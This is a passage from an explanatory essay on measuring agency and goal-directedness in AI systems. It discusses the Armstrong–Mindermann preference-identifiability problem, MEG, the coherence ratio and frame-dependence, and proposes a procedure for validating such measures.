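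The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are nearly as short as the shortest one:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy out of habit.
- The person wants only to follow the policy, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates following the policy, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

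Any explanation that fits must produce the policy when run, and a short piece of extra code can then turn that policy into any of the three explanations. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes little code, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as long as its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and biases are complicated. In one experiment, how much people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians, for example, explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

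A critic objected that this argument would also rule out physics. We could explain every past event with an empty initial state and a law that lists all the events, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. The critic added that a sensible account can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If a person's goals and planning generate their actions, the shortest program that produces those actions might compute them from the goals and planning. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they need the same program plus extra code.

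Defenders replied that known physical theories divide clearly into laws and initial conditions, whereas a brain probably doesn't contain a single reward function that it tries to maximise. The shortest program for a person's behaviour therefore need not divide into a goal and a planner. Even if it does, the reversed explanation is almost as short. If the reversal takes three extra bits, a simplicity prior favours the original by only 8 to 1, and observing behaviour can't change those odds, because both explanations predict the same actions.

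The critic is right that the conjecture is unproven, but the near-ties don't depend on it. How much the near-ties matter depends on the purpose of the measurement. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes Dennett's stance, which we take to predict behaviour, from one we take to learn what people want so that we can satisfy it. We can predict a cleaner that always moves without knowing whether it wants the kitchen or the hall. But someone who plans to repair its sensor needs to know, because the cleaner will then settle in the room it wants.

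MEG gives a goal and its reverse the same score, so it can measure how goal-directed a policy is without settling which of the two the agent pursues. But it assumes that the agent plans as a noisy maximiser, so a low score may mean only that the agent plans in some other way. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about planners and rewards "normative" when they cannot be inferred from observation alone. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

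### Agency relative to a frame

Whether the cleaner is making a mistake also depends on whether the stuck sensor counts as part of it. If it does, the cleaner makes a mistake every time it leaves the kitchen, but if the sensor is part of the environment, the cleaner is responding sensibly to false information.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition with four conditions, and argue that each requires a choice:

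| Condition for agency | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person |
| It is the source of its own actions | A set of causal variables | A wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | A rule for which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 °C |
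| It adapts its behaviour to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different actions in different states, but always the same action in the same state |

The measures in the flat require the same kinds of choice. Someone has to decide what counts as a state, which goals to allow and where the runs start.

Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave it to later work to define a frame mathematically, prove their claim and give a rule for choosing a frame. Their examples make a good case that an observer has to choose a frame. Their claim that the choice is arbitrary is stronger, because two plausible frames can disagree without being equally good. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve to select one.

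A quantity can depend on a frame and still be measurable. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, but physics has an exact rule for converting one into the other. Nobody has found a comparable rule for agency. We can still look for verdicts that hold in many frames. In the flat, going to the kitchen and staying there gets the highest score in every column of the table, whereas the score for staying put depends on where the runs start.

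### Is agency one thing?

The search for a correct measure assumes that there is one property to measure. Some writers on AI safety argue that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists independently of our interests. They compare it to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, in which whether someone is still the same person is a question about other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time. "Agent" may likewise be a convenient summary of facts about how a system maintains itself, processes information and makes decisions. The summary works well for people because these features usually occur together, but in AI systems they may not.

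Others reply that this standard is too strict. Biology relies on many concepts without sharp boundaries, and agency may be as real as those. Evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce systems that pursue goals, which gives the concept some basis in nature. The sceptics also accept that the concept is useful.

If the sceptics are right, no single number can be the true degree of agency, and it makes more sense to report several. One proposal describes each candidate goal by four numbers:

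- how complex the goal is
- how often the system reaches it across many environments, with a deduction for goals that random actions reach easily
- how quickly the system gets there compared with the best policy
- how well the goal predicts the system's actions

A system could then score high on one and low on another. The cleaner with the stuck sensor, for example, reaches the kitchen but never stays there.

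### A validation procedure

**Exact values.** We can start with an environment slightly larger than the flat, with five states and three actions, which give 243 policies. If we draw 100,000 random reward functions and solve the MDP for each, an average policy is optimal about 411 times, so we know its coherence ratio to within about 5%. This takes under two minutes at a thousand solutions per second. We can then compare a classifier's estimates with these values for all 243 policies, and repeat the test with more states to see whether the errors grow.

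Next, we need policies for which we know the right answer because of how we made them. Exact solutions of an MDP are known maximisers, and adding noise with a chosen β gives imperfect ones. Training an agent on a reward is less reliable, because the agent may not learn to pursue it. The non-maximisers should include more than random policies, because a classifier that only detects signs of training would pass a test against those. A better control is an agent trained for just as long on rewards that change in every episode, since it shows signs of training but has had no stable goal to learn.

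These cases test the estimate much better than the concept, because whoever builds them has already decided what counts as a maximiser. Xu and Rivera met this problem in their inconclusive Taxi tests. They expected policies from tree search to look more goal-directed than the policies they started from, because researchers often cite tree search as an example of how a goal-directed system works inside. The ratings did not support this, so either the classifiers or the expectation could be wrong. Xu and Rivera advise against putting much weight on results from these tests, whether positive or negative.

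To check the calibration of a method that reports 95% confidence intervals, we can apply it to 1,000 artificial agents with known scores. About 950 of the intervals should contain the true score. If only 900 do, the method is overconfident. A classifier's probabilities need a similar check.

We should recompute the scores with different priors, baselines, variables, discount factors and starting states, and publish the range of results. For program-based scores, we should also vary the reference machine. A ranking that stays the same across these changes is more informative than a precise score from one setting.

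**New environments.** Finally, we can fit a goal in one environment and use it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose a cleaner stays in the kitchen, and we conclude that it will choose the kitchen with probability 0.99 at every move. We then start it in the hall. If it stays there, the prediction's log loss is 4.6 nats per move, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so ten moves are more than enough to reject the goal. If it goes to the kitchen, the loss is only 0.01 nats per move. This test can expose a goal that fitted by accident, but it can't distinguish a goal from its opposite combined with a reversed planner.

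Published studies have carried out parts of this procedure. The table compares the main experiments on MEG and the coherence ratio.

| Step | MacDermott and colleagues | Xu and Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | For known goals only | Judged classifiers by their loss and by transfer to new data |
| Known cases | Optimal policies, with and without added random actions | Policies of known origin, altered policies and tree-search policies |
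| Calibration | None | Reported accuracy and loss |
| Other choices | Different goal sizes, but only goals about states | Several pairs of samplers, levels of sparsity and types of MDP |
| New environments | None, as every test used CliffWorld | Many random MDPs, and a second set of mathematics problems for LLaMA-2 |

Studies of other measures have taken some of the same steps. Orseau and colleagues used six grid runs as known cases, and the Dutch budget experiment used simulated choosers in the same way. Vadinský varied the sample of programs and the number of actions in the AIQ test. Mazeika and colleagues checked their fitted utilities only on further questions of the same kind, whereas Zhou and Ackerman also tested such utilities against a different kind of behaviour.
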